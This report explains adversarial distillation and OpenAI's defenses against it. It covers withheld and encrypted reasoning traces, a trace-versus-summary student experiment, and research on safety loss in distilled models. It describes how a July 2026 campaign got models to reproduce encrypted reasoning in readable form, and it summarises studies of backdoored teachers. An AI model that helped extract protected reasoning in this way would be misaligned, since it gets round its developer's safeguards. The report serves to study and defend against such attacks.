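# OpenAI's defenses against adversarial distillation of its models

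## What did OpenAI publish, and what is adversarial distillation?

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it routinely, often to make small, cheap models out of large, expensive ones. Adversarial distillation is systematic distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer. American AI companies have accused several Chinese rivals of it. On November 20, 2026, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, an account of how it defends its own models. The paper covers the company's reasons for treating copying as a safety problem, its defenses, and some measurements of how well they work, followed by a section on national security and advice to other developers.

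OpenAI lists four layers of defense: model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes each one in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). In training, the model learns to recognize and refuse questions meant to extract its hidden reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. The safeguards around the model include classifiers, which are smaller models that sort requests and responses into suspicious and acceptable. They also include restrictions in the API, the interface through which developers' software sends requests to a model. For detection, OpenAI looks across many accounts for signs that a single operation runs them. For enforcement, it acts against those accounts together, and it says this affects thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

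A Chinese article, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), also lists four layers but divides them differently, splitting the protections on single requests into more than one layer and treating the account closures separately. It says OpenAI wants distillers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher price. This goal is fairly modest, since a defense could meet it without completely stopping any determined rival.

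Most of the effort goes into protecting the text that a model writes while it is still working on a problem, because of how a student model learns.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) describe the form of distillation that developers commonly use with language models. The distiller prepares a set of queries, $q_1$ to $q_n$, sends each one to the teacher, and stores the response $r_i$ with its query. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, so a distiller who wants a model that programs well will mostly send programming tasks.

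The stored pairs then serve as teaching material for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Fine-tuning adjusts the student so as to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(S; D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

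Here $D$ is the collection of query-response pairs, $r_i^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's response to query $i$, and $r_i^{(<t)}$ is all the tokens before it. $P_S$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token, given the query and the teacher's preceding tokens. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is zero only if the student assigns a probability of 1 to every teacher token.

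Suppose the query is to write 91 as a product of primes, and the teacher's response consists of three tokens: "7", "×" and "13". Before training, the student gives "7" a probability of 0.5. Given the "7", it gives "×" a probability of 0.8, and given "7 ×" it gives "13" a probability of only 0.1. With natural logarithms the loss on this response is

$$-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.1 = 0.693 + 0.223 + 2.303 = 3.219$$

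The "13" accounts for more than two thirds of the total loss, so training can reduce the loss most by raising that token's probability. If fine-tuning raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.105 + 0.051 + 0.511 = 0.667. A real distiller does the same with a very large number of responses, most of them far longer than three tokens.

The formula has no term for whether the teacher is right, so a student that trains on a wrong response will learn to reproduce the mistake. The formula also has no term for anything inside the teacher, such as its parameters or code. The student needs only the teacher's text, which anyone with an account can get. This makes distillation convenient and hard to prevent, and Ma and colleagues note that it costs a fraction of what it takes to train the original.

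### What a reasoning trace adds

Many current models write at length as they work through a task, before giving an answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Ma and colleagues represent a response with its reasoning as a sequence $r = (s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k, a)$, where each $s$ is an intermediate step and $a$ is the final answer.

The steps for factoring 91 might be to rule out 2 because 91 is odd, 3 because its digits add up to 10, and 5 because it ends in 1, and then to find that 7 goes into it 13 times. A student that sees only "7 × 13" can lower its loss by memorizing that answer, which doesn't help it factor 119. If the data also includes the steps, the loss sums over every token in them, so the student is learning to reproduce a procedure that works on 119 too.

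This argument is based on how training works, and Ma and colleagues take it as a premise that traces carry "rich supervision signals" beyond what questions and answers contain. Their own experiments give it some indirect support. When they rewrote a teacher's traces to make them worse for training but kept the final answers correct, the students' accuracy fell by up to 61.3%. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, got a similar effect by changing how the teacher picks its tokens. On two collections of mathematics problems, their students did markedly worse than students of an ordinary teacher with the same accuracy. These results show that students learn from what is in a trace, but not that they would learn less from a shortened trace or none at all. OpenAI's own experiment with student models addresses the comparison with shortened traces.

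Developers have responded by withholding the traces. OpenAI calls the reasoning it withholds protected reasoning. Its September 30, 2026 post, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes protected reasoning as the model's internal record for working through a task, and warns that extracting it can reveal information left out of the answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Users instead get a reasoning summary, which is a shortened account of what the model did. For example, someone who asked for the factors of 91 might read that the model tried small primes in turn.

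Summaries are enough for a person who wants to follow along, but the model may need the reasoning itself when the conversation continues. Without it, a programming assistant that has spent several minutes working out why a test fails might have to work it out again after the user's next message. The simplest solution is for OpenAI to keep the conversation, including the reasoning traces, on its own servers, but some customers are not allowed to let OpenAI store their clients' messages. The software engineer Goedecke explains on his blog that OpenAI sends these customers the chain of thought in encrypted form, so they can include it in the conversation without being able to read it.

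After the model reasons and answers, OpenAI's server encrypts the reasoning trace and sends it to the developer's software with the visible answer. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes this encrypted block as opaque data that the developer is not meant to look at. The software stores the block and sends it back with the user's next message, and the server can then recover the reasoning for the model to use. OpenAI's API specification, reproduced in the developer-forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, tells developers who manage their own conversation history to return these reasoning items on later turns.

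Encrypted reasoning therefore gives other people the text that OpenAI wants to protect, in a form they can't read directly. The encryption appears not to have been broken. The weak point was the model, which has to be able to use the encrypted text. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the operators of a July 2026 campaign, which OpenAI later disclosed, got the models to reproduce such reasoning in readable form.

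### Authorized and adversarial distillation

Proper and improper distillation use the same training procedure, so the distinction between them has to rest on something else. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief published by the Frontier Model Forum on February 23, 2026, is the most systematic attempt to define it. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its definitions come from companies whose models are being copied.

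The Forum counts distillation as authorized when it happens within a company, or when an open model comes with a permissive license. In those cases, the developer can often train the student on more than text, including the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token and the activity inside the teacher's network. In adversarial distillation, by the Forum's account, access is often covert or indirect, and the distiller has only the teacher's outputs. The distiller often also breaks the developer's terms of use. How capable the student becomes depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and partly on how much computing power is available to train on them. Developers of closed models can try to limit the number of outputs, as OpenAI's defenses do.

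The Forum describes five methods and says that people also use all of them for benign reasons. It does not specify those reasons, so the ones in the right-hand column are this report's own examples.

| Method | What the distiller wants from the teacher | An innocent request that looks much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought exfiltration | The reasoning behind answers to hard problems, in bulk | A physics student asks a model to show its working |
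| Chain-of-thought critiquing | Corrections to reasoning that the distiller supplies | A researcher asks for holes in a draft argument |
| Chain-of-thought autograding | The criteria and judgments a model applies when it grades answers | A company has a model mark the replies of its customer-service bot |
| Prompt generation for reinforcement learning | Responses to compare with the student's, until the two are hard to tell apart | A buyer compares two models on the same questions |
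| Synthetic data generation | Pairs of inputs and responses to fine-tune on | A software team generates sample data for testing |

Reinforcement learning, in the fourth row, is further training that rewards a model for good results. Here, a separate program classifies responses as the teacher's or the student's, and the student is rewarded when the program mistakes its responses for the teacher's.

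Only exfiltration directly targets the reasoning trace that developers withhold. Synthetic data generation can use ordinary answers alone, and critiquing and grading use explanations that a customer would normally have good reason to request. Hiding the trace hinders exfiltration, which the Forum regards as one of the most urgent approaches, but does little against these other methods, at least when the distiller can pass for a normal customer.

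The Forum lists four kinds of capability that distillers seek: mathematical and scientific reasoning; agentic coding and tool use, meaning the ability to complete long programming tasks with little help; the interpretation of images and diagrams; and general reasoning, which is attractive because it transfers to unfamiliar tasks. Someone planning cyberattacks would want the coding ability. These capabilities are also among the main things paying customers want from a frontier model, so the subject of a request reveals little about its purpose.

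Other definitions differ from the Forum's in ways that could matter. OpenAI's September post defined adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of one model's outputs, including its reasoning, to build, copy or improve another. That definition doesn't mention harm. The November document, according to 日本時事新聞, uses the term more narrowly, for using another company's outputs without permission to build a model of similar ability and releasing it without equivalent safeguards. A rival that copied a model without permission but gave the copy excellent safeguards would meet the September definition but perhaps not the November one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) emphasizes secrecy and scale, describing "covert, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract one model's capabilities and replicate them in another. OpenAI's and the Forum's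 definitions both specify a lack of permission, and this report bases its own definition on that.

### Three cases

A company that distills its own model needs no one else's permission, and no definition in circulation treats this as adversarial. It is probably the most familiar use of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post otherwise devoted to accusing competitors, says that frontier labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and released their weights.

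A developer who uses a model's outputs to train a narrow tool, such as a program that sorts insurance claims, is harder to classify. Distillation through the teacher company's own channel is fairly clearly authorized. Savani and colleagues observe that OpenAI offers distillation as a service within its API, and CNAS mentions distillation tools for its enterprise customers. The Forum describes two situations in which distillation is authorized, in-house work and open licenses, and neither quite fits this case, although its brief says elsewhere that developers may authorize distillation to adapt models to specialized fields.

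Whether the developer may save the outputs and train on them depends largely on the purpose. OpenAI's usage rules, which took effect the same day it published its document, forbid using its models and their outputs to build a substitute for them, and a claims sorter is not a substitute. The rules also forbid any attempt to extract protected reasoning, with no exception for small or harmless projects. The developer could therefore train the claims sorter on ordinary answers without breaking either rule, but would break the second by trying to extract the reasoning traces.

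It is also unclear when a narrow tool counts as a competitor, since OpenAI sells general-purpose models, which compete with a great many things. Industry practice has been looser than the rules suggest. *The distillation panic*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, calls distillation through closed APIs a long-standing grey area. Its author's institute, Ai2, distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones, and Elon Musk's company xAI turned out to have distilled from OpenAI. Neither case looks much like a covert foreign campaign, but both may well have involved "unauthorized use", depending on what the terms said and how strictly one reads them.

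A rival that collects reasoning traces in bulk meets all of the definitions, unless it goes on to match the original model's safeguards. It collects the traces systematically and without permission, in order to build a competing model. In February, Anthropic described campaigns by three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, that together generated more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures cover attempts to extract the model's capabilities in general, not just its reasoning.

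Words like "attack" somewhat overstate the legal position. Toner (2026), testifying before the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April, spoke of "so-called" distillation attacks and described what the American companies had alleged as a breach of their terms of service, "i.e. a contractual violation". OpenAI's description of the July campaign is consistent with this. It wrote that the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. They sent requests to a service that was open to them and got back more than OpenAI had meant to give.

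Toner also specified that the 16 million interactions were ones Anthropic "judged to be" distillation attempts. A company like Anthropic or OpenAI can see the requests and the accounts, but it can't see whether anyone is training a student model and has to infer that from the pattern of use.

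## Why does OpenAI call copying a safety problem, and does its experiment show it?

OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to stop rivals from training on its models' outputs. It also says that copying is dangerous, and OpenAI's November document begins with a section headed "Why distillation is a safety issue". The argument, as 日本時事新聞 reports it, goes roughly like this:

1. Some capabilities of frontier models are dual-use, meaning that they help attackers as well as defenders.
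2. Distillation transfers these capabilities to the student.
3. The safeguards that limit their use in the original do not necessarily transfer with them.
4. Copies therefore raise the risk of misuse.

The Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument in its brief, warning that malicious actors could replicate a model's core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". In both versions of the argument, a copy might have good safeguards, but no one can count on that.

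OpenAI ran its own experiment on the transfer of capabilities, but most of the evidence on safeguards comes from academic researchers working with much smaller models.

### Capabilities that help both sides

OpenAI's examples are cybersecurity and biology. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and a model that assists with biological research could also help someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

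The evidence is clearest in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *path to astra*, an account of the Astra model's risks, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browser components and similar programs. A defender might want a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and an attacker could use the same exploit unchanged. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability also doesn't depend on who is using the model. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

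Such skills are clearly dual-use, but a copy might not add much to what attackers already have. 日本時事新聞 also reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, showed more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code in an evaluation by Japan's AI safety body. If open models are gaining this ability through their developers' own work, a stolen capability makes less difference, but if the gains come partly from distillation, the same result supports OpenAI's argument. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the case.

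### OpenAI's experiment with summaries and traces

Few people doubt that distillation can transfer capability in general. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) note in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a paper on defenses, that some students have matched or surpassed their teachers. OpenAI tested a narrower question, whether a student gains more cyber capability from exact reasoning traces than from the summaries that users see.

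日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of the set-up. OpenAI gave programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks to the teacher, an "Astra-class" model. Two students started from the same base model, and one learned from the teacher's reasoning summaries while the other learned from its full traces. OpenAI then gave both students a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and tested them on two cyber tests, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro.

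It also varied the inference budget, which is how much text a model may generate while solving a task. OpenAI measures this in weighted tokens, and the largest budget was about 520,000.

| Test | Stage | Budget (weighted tokens) | Summaries | Full traces | Advantage of traces (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
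| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% | −4.4 |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests at the largest budget, before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI concludes that traces of permitted work, if leaked in bulk, can teach skills beyond the original tasks, and that protecting the traces therefore limits the transfer of capability. This transfer beyond the original tasks is probably the most important part of the result for the safety argument, because the teacher did only programming and defensive work, while ExploitBench tests exploitation. A distiller could gain skill at exploitation without requesting anything that a safety classifier ought to block.

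The summaries were still quite useful, though. After reinforcement learning, the student that had seen only summaries reached 73% of the trace student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. It also beat the trace student's scores from before reinforcement learning, by 26.2% to 20.3% on ExploitBench and 30.6% to 13.3% on SEC-bench Pro. On SEC-bench Pro, light reinforcement learning raised the summary student's score by 29.1 points, more than twice the 11.8-point gap between the two students beforehand. A rival with traces would presumably use reinforcement learning too, so the traces still have value, but a rival without them can still build a fairly capable model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) goes further, reporting equal gains in reasoning from data that current APIs readily provide.

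The last row of the table is the odd one because the summary student beat the trace student on ExploitBench, 18.0% to 13.6%, with a budget of only about 16,000 weighted tokens. When the budget was about 32 times larger, the trace student led 36.0% to 26.2%. One plausible explanation is that a student trained on full traces learns to work at length, as its teacher does, and runs out of tokens when the budget is small. A student trained on summaries learns a terser style, so it does better on a small budget but gains less from a larger one.

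webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports the result with similar qualifications: exact traces "generally" led to better scores after supervised fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning the advantage persisted at higher budgets. For the safety argument, the high budgets are arguably the ones to worry about. Someone planning a serious attack can afford to let a model run for a long time on one target. Someone who wants a cheap model for routine use may lose little by training on summaries.

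### What the scores leave unknown

The missing detail in the coverage limits how much one can conclude from the experiment. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor webindia123 gives a score for the base model without distillation or mentions error bars, and both describe a single comparison. 日本時事新聞 specifies that the two students shared one base model and says OpenAI plans to continue testing with other students and training procedures.

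The most important number for judging how much a student learned from its teacher is the baseline, meaning the score the same model would have reached with the same reinforcement learning and no teacher. If that score were 25% on ExploitBench, the summaries added only 1.2 points and the traces 11.0, so withholding the traces blocks almost 90% of the transfer. If it were 5%, the summaries added 21.2 points and the traces 31.0, so withholding the traces blocks less than a third. The published scores are compatible with both cases, which would justify quite different amounts of effort to protect traces.

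Even an untouched base model might not be enough of a comparison. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models to reason about finance. A model that learned from its own outputs scored the same as one that learned from a more advanced Chinese teacher model. Some of what looks like transfer may therefore come from practice on the right kind of task. Training a control student on its own attempts at OpenAI's programming and security tasks would show how much of the gain came from Astra.

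As for error bars, the size of the tests makes a large difference. If a benchmark consists of $n$ separate tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error of the difference between two scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the ExploitBench scores of 26.2% and 36.0%, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points with 100 tasks and 2.1 points with 1,000. A 9.8-point difference would arise by chance about one time in eight with 100 tasks and practically never with 1,000. The 4.4-point reversal at the small budget is weaker evidence, at less than one standard error with 100 tasks. This formula covers only the chance variation from which tasks are in the test. Training the same student twice can also give different results, and only repeating the training would show how much they vary. The traces' advantage in all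 four comparisons at the largest budget is some reassurance, although the four are not independent, since the same two students produced all of them.

The experiment also used only one base model, so we can't tell how far the result generalizes. A stronger student might learn more from a summary because it could fill in the missing steps itself, or it might learn more from a trace because it could follow it better. This matters because frontier rivals have stronger base models than most academic experiments use.

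Finally, the experiment measured capability. The accounts of it describe no test of whether either student would refuse a harmful request, so the claim about safeguards needs other evidence.

### Do a teacher's safeguards survive distillation?

Some safeguards cannot transfer to a student model because they are not in the original model. OpenAI's classifiers and account closures protect a service that OpenAI runs, so they don't cover a student running on someone else's computers. Refusals could transfer, because OpenAI trains them into the model and they appear in its text, but whether they do is an open question.

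Researchers who work on defenses tend to assume that copying a model weakens its safety training. Hartman and colleagues write that distilled models "often lose" their teacher's safety alignment, and cite two papers. One of these, *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025), describes a rather extreme case. Jahan and Sun collected 25,000 harmless answers from a medical model, Meditron-7B, and spent about $12 training a Llama-3 student on them. The student gave unsafe output on 86% of adversarial prompts. The teacher did so on 66%, so it had few refusals to pass on. The student's result is better compared with that of the same Llama model before this training, which gave unsafe output on only 46% of the prompts.

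A base model usually comes with some refusals from its original developer, and the evidence that distillation weakens them is fairly consistent. Two other research groups measured this effect. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used ordinary harmless instructions. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make student models safer by training them on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into unsafe answers. The tests differ, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

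| Study | Student | Teaching material | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and Sun | Llama-3 8B | Harmless medical answers | 46% | 86% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B | Harmless instructions | 12.2% | 39.8% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | Harmless instructions | 11.6% | 19.6% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 3B | Harmless instructions | 17.7% | 30.8% |
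| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | o1-mini's refusals | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | o1-mini's refusals | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | o1-mini's refusals | 5.7% | 8.3% |

All seven students got worse, though the small rise for Zhang and colleagues' Llama student was not statistically significant. Distillation may not be the only cause. Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the same students on reference answers, without a teacher. The Qwen student then gave unsafe answers 31.9% of the time, slightly more than after distillation, while the Llama and Gemma students' rates rose to 22.5% and 13.3%. So some of the damage comes from any further training on harmless text, whoever wrote it. Formatting also mattered. When the researchers left out the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, the Qwen student's rate barely moved, though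 the Llama student's still rose to 29.8%. Their students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which a distiller of a closed model can't get.

The results of Zhang and colleagues are more surprising because the students lost the behavior that their teacher was demonstrating. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. The researchers suspect that one cause was "boundary responses", answers that stay safe while discussing a sensitive subject in some detail. These made up about a third of the training data, and removing them reduced the loss of safety and in some students reversed it. Even a rival that tried to copy OpenAI's refusals could therefore end up with a less safe model, at least if it did so naively.

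The simplest reason to expect a student not to learn its teacher's refusals is that most distillers would not try to copy them. If a distiller collects only responses to programming tasks, the training data will contain no examples of how the teacher responds to a request for malware. Any refusals that do end up in the data are useless for teaching programming, so the distiller has good reason to delete them.

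*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) supports this experimentally. Its teacher models had hidden triggers and refused almost every time one appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on the teachers' full probabilities could inherit substantially more. Training on text did transfer more general properties, such as performance associated with a benchmark. A secret trigger is artificial, but an ordinary refusal is also a reaction to a rare kind of input, so it might be hard to transfer for the same reason.

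Yu and colleagues at the company CTGT found a similar pattern while investigating the opposite concern, that American firms might import Chinese censorship by training on Chinese models. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched control questions. The student models learned finance from it, and their censorship stayed at the level of the original American base model. Refusing to discuss a political event is technically much like refusing to write malware, and an exercise about bond prices is unlikely to prompt either refusal.

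*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) is more encouraging about copies, because it found that they can pick up a teacher's caution. Tang and Yen made two teachers from one model, Qwen3-32B, by training it in two ways on the same 22 short scenarios. One teacher learned to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of a business goal, and the other learned to avoid it. Both then answered thousands of ordinary science and reasoning questions, and students trained on only the correct answers. The text contained no harmful requests or refusals, yet the students took on their teachers' attitudes. In a test where a model must choose between its assignment and human safety, one student model chose the safe option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other.

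The signal seems to lie in small word choices. At about 2% of positions in the text, the two teachers would have picked different next words, often ordinary ones. When Tang and Yen excluded these positions from training, the difference between the students shrank by 29% for one base model and 59% for another. If this happens with frontier models, a student of a careful OpenAI model might become somewhat more careful without anyone intending it.

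It is less clear how far this undermines OpenAI's premise. The students showed no consistent pattern on two standard tests of refusal, but the two teachers barely differed on those tests. On one of them, the cautious teacher complied with 5.0% of harmful requests and the reckless one with 5.5%. The students had almost no difference to inherit, so the results are weak evidence about whether refusals transfer as attitudes do. The transfer of attitudes also depended on the pairing of teacher and student. It was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and one student showed hardly any of it.

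Distilled models did better on some other safety measures and worse on others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared several ways of teaching models to reason. Distilled models leaked private information less than ordinary instruction-tuned models, in one test 5.1% of the time against 22.4%. But they were slightly more toxic on harmless prompts (20.3% against 17.7%) and produced stereotypes about twice as often.

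Together, these studies support the cautious version of the premise, which is that a copier who does nothing about safety will probably get a model that refuses less than its teacher, and quite possibly less than its own base model. But almost all of the students had 8 billion parameters or fewer, while companies such as Moonshot AI train far larger models and put them through many more stages of training after distillation.

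### From a copy without safeguards to more misuse

A copier can restore safeguards in those later stages. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. They were 2.17% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content, and worse at refusing. Additional safety training then brought them above the base models. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a 25.3% gain in safety for a distilled R1 model after training on safety data from a Qwen model.

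Safety training of this kind can make a model less capable. In *ThinkSafe*, models that learned from another model family's safety data consistently got worse at reasoning, and the student models trained by Zhang and colleagues lost between 4.6 and 7.8 points on a school mathematics test. A company that copies a model to catch up with its rivals would therefore have some reason to skip this training.

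DeepSeek's own models suggest that developers sometimes skip safety training when they distill a model. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the company gave R1 a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward, based on 106,000 labeled prompts. It then trained smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from R1, and its documentation mentions no safety training for these. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model was less safe in every safety test after distillation from R1. DeepSeek needed nobody's permission to distill R1. This is awkward for OpenAI's argument, because the danger comes from capable models with weak safeguards, and an authorized copy can have weak safeguards as easily as an unauthorized one. Preventing unauthorized copying reduces the number of such models only if the copiers are less careful than the customers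 and developers who distill with permission. That may well be true, but the experiments on student models can't establish it, because it depends on how particular companies behave.

The size of the added risk also depends on how good the copies are. OpenAI's trace student scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, while Astra scored 100%. The test conditions may have differed, but the student was evidently far behind. A rival could do better with more traces and more reinforcement learning than the light round OpenAI used, or worse because it would first have to get the traces past OpenAI's defenses.

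OpenAI's argument is therefore about what copies could do, and a further version of it concerns foreign actors and national security. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor webindia123 mentions an actual attack that used a distilled copy. That is weak evidence of safety, because an investigator who recovers malicious code often could not tell which model wrote it, let alone which model that one was distilled from.

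## How does OpenAI find and stop coordinated campaigns?

Training a student model takes a lot of data, and a single account that requested all of it would be easy to spot. Distillers therefore spread their requests over many accounts, so OpenAI looks for coordinated groups of accounts as well as suspicious requests. The best-documented case is a July 2026 campaign, which OpenAI disclosed on September 30.

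### The July 2026 campaign

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) dates the start of the campaign to July 1. Volume stayed low for about three weeks, but on July 24 and 25 more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests matching what OpenAI calls a "relevant extraction pattern". The operators carried encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked a model there to write it out in readable form. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28.

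The 16,000 requests from those two days were attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded. Even if all of them did, they would equal only 2% of the roughly 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into its smaller models. A narrower project needs fewer samples, though. Jahan and Sun changed a small model's behavior considerably with 25,000 answers. The 16,000 also excludes anything the operators collected on other days in July.

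OpenAI later connected more than 15,000 users to the same type of request, but press accounts explain the number differently. Johnson writes that the count of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by July 28, which would mean the campaign nearly quadrupled in three days. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI found these users "upon further investigation", so many of them may have been active before OpenAI noticed them. The second account seems more likely, since companies usually search their old records after finding an attack.

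It is also unclear when OpenAI first noticed the campaign. Johnson says OpenAI spotted the low-level activity on July 1, but OpenAI refers only to the "earliest observed activity", which it could have found in its records afterwards. If OpenAI was watching from the start, it let a small operation run for more than three weeks. If it noticed the operation only because of the surge on July 24, a distiller who never sent a surge might have gone on for much longer.

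OpenAI banned the accounts. Johnson reports that it also improved its controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, expanded its network monitoring, and fixed the flaw that had let users recover the reasoning in a second conversation.

### Who ran the campaign?

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. It has not said how large the core cluster was, so the attribution might cover most of the 15,000 users or a small fraction of them.

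Some of the coverage went further than OpenAI did. Johnson describes the individuals as working "on behalf of" Moonshot, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, presents the accusation as one against the company itself. OpenAI's phrase "associated with" is weaker, because it could describe contractors or staff acting on their own initiative as well as employees following instructions.

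The rest of the activity could have several explanations. The 15,000 users made a similar type of request, which is stronger evidence of a shared technique than of a shared employer. Some may have copied the technique from others or discovered it independently. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August, so at least one other group had found something close to it. Some of the users may also have been hobbyists curious about the hidden reasoning.

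OpenAI published no technical evidence for its attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That is reasonable, because distillers who learn which details exposed them can change those details. But other accusations have included more explanation. In February, Anthropic said it had traced three campaigns to specific companies "with high confidence" through internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, and other signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check that evidence either, but they know what kind of evidence it is. OpenAI was also more specific in its February disclosure to a House of Representatives committee. Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes the company as alleging that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S.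 AI models".

Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but neither his article nor The Hacker News' report the next day includes a reply. Some people had suspected Moonshot of distillation earlier, because its Kimi K3 model, released on July 16, did so well on a programming leaderboard. 林 (2026), in *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Kimi's enterprise business, denied this on July 21 and attributed the improvement to original changes to the architecture. He named three techniques Moonshot had developed, including a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was criticizing K3 at the time for undermining the returns on frontier models, but even he thought distillation could not account for its performance.

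Huang's denial is consistent with what OpenAI said in September. The surge of requests came eight days after K3's release, too late to have contributed to K3, although Moonshot or someone else could have used the results in a later model. Huang was also answering a question about one model, and 林 doesn't report him saying that Moonshot never trains on other companies' outputs.

Another accusation makes OpenAI's claim somewhat more plausible. In September, according to The Hacker News, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Anthropic's model Claude, shown the customers Claude's responses as if they came from Kimi, and kept some of the exchanges for training. If true, this would show that Moonshot was willing to train on a competitor's outputs without permission, but not who sent the requests to OpenAI in July.

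### Linking accounts that look unrelated

On July 24 and 25, users in the campaign averaged four suspicious requests each. Toner's figures for Anthropic's February cases work out to about 670 interactions per account. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counted everything it judged to be distillation over each whole campaign, while OpenAI counted one type of request over two days. Even so, limiting each account's usage would do little against someone who sends two such requests a day from each of 4,000 accounts.

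In the July campaign, OpenAI could search for a distinctive type of request once it knew what to look for. Many distillers don't need such unusual requests, and theirs can look like a student's. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a February memo in which OpenAI told lawmakers that Chinese AI companies and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors. The same usage could also be highly beneficial for ordinary research, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

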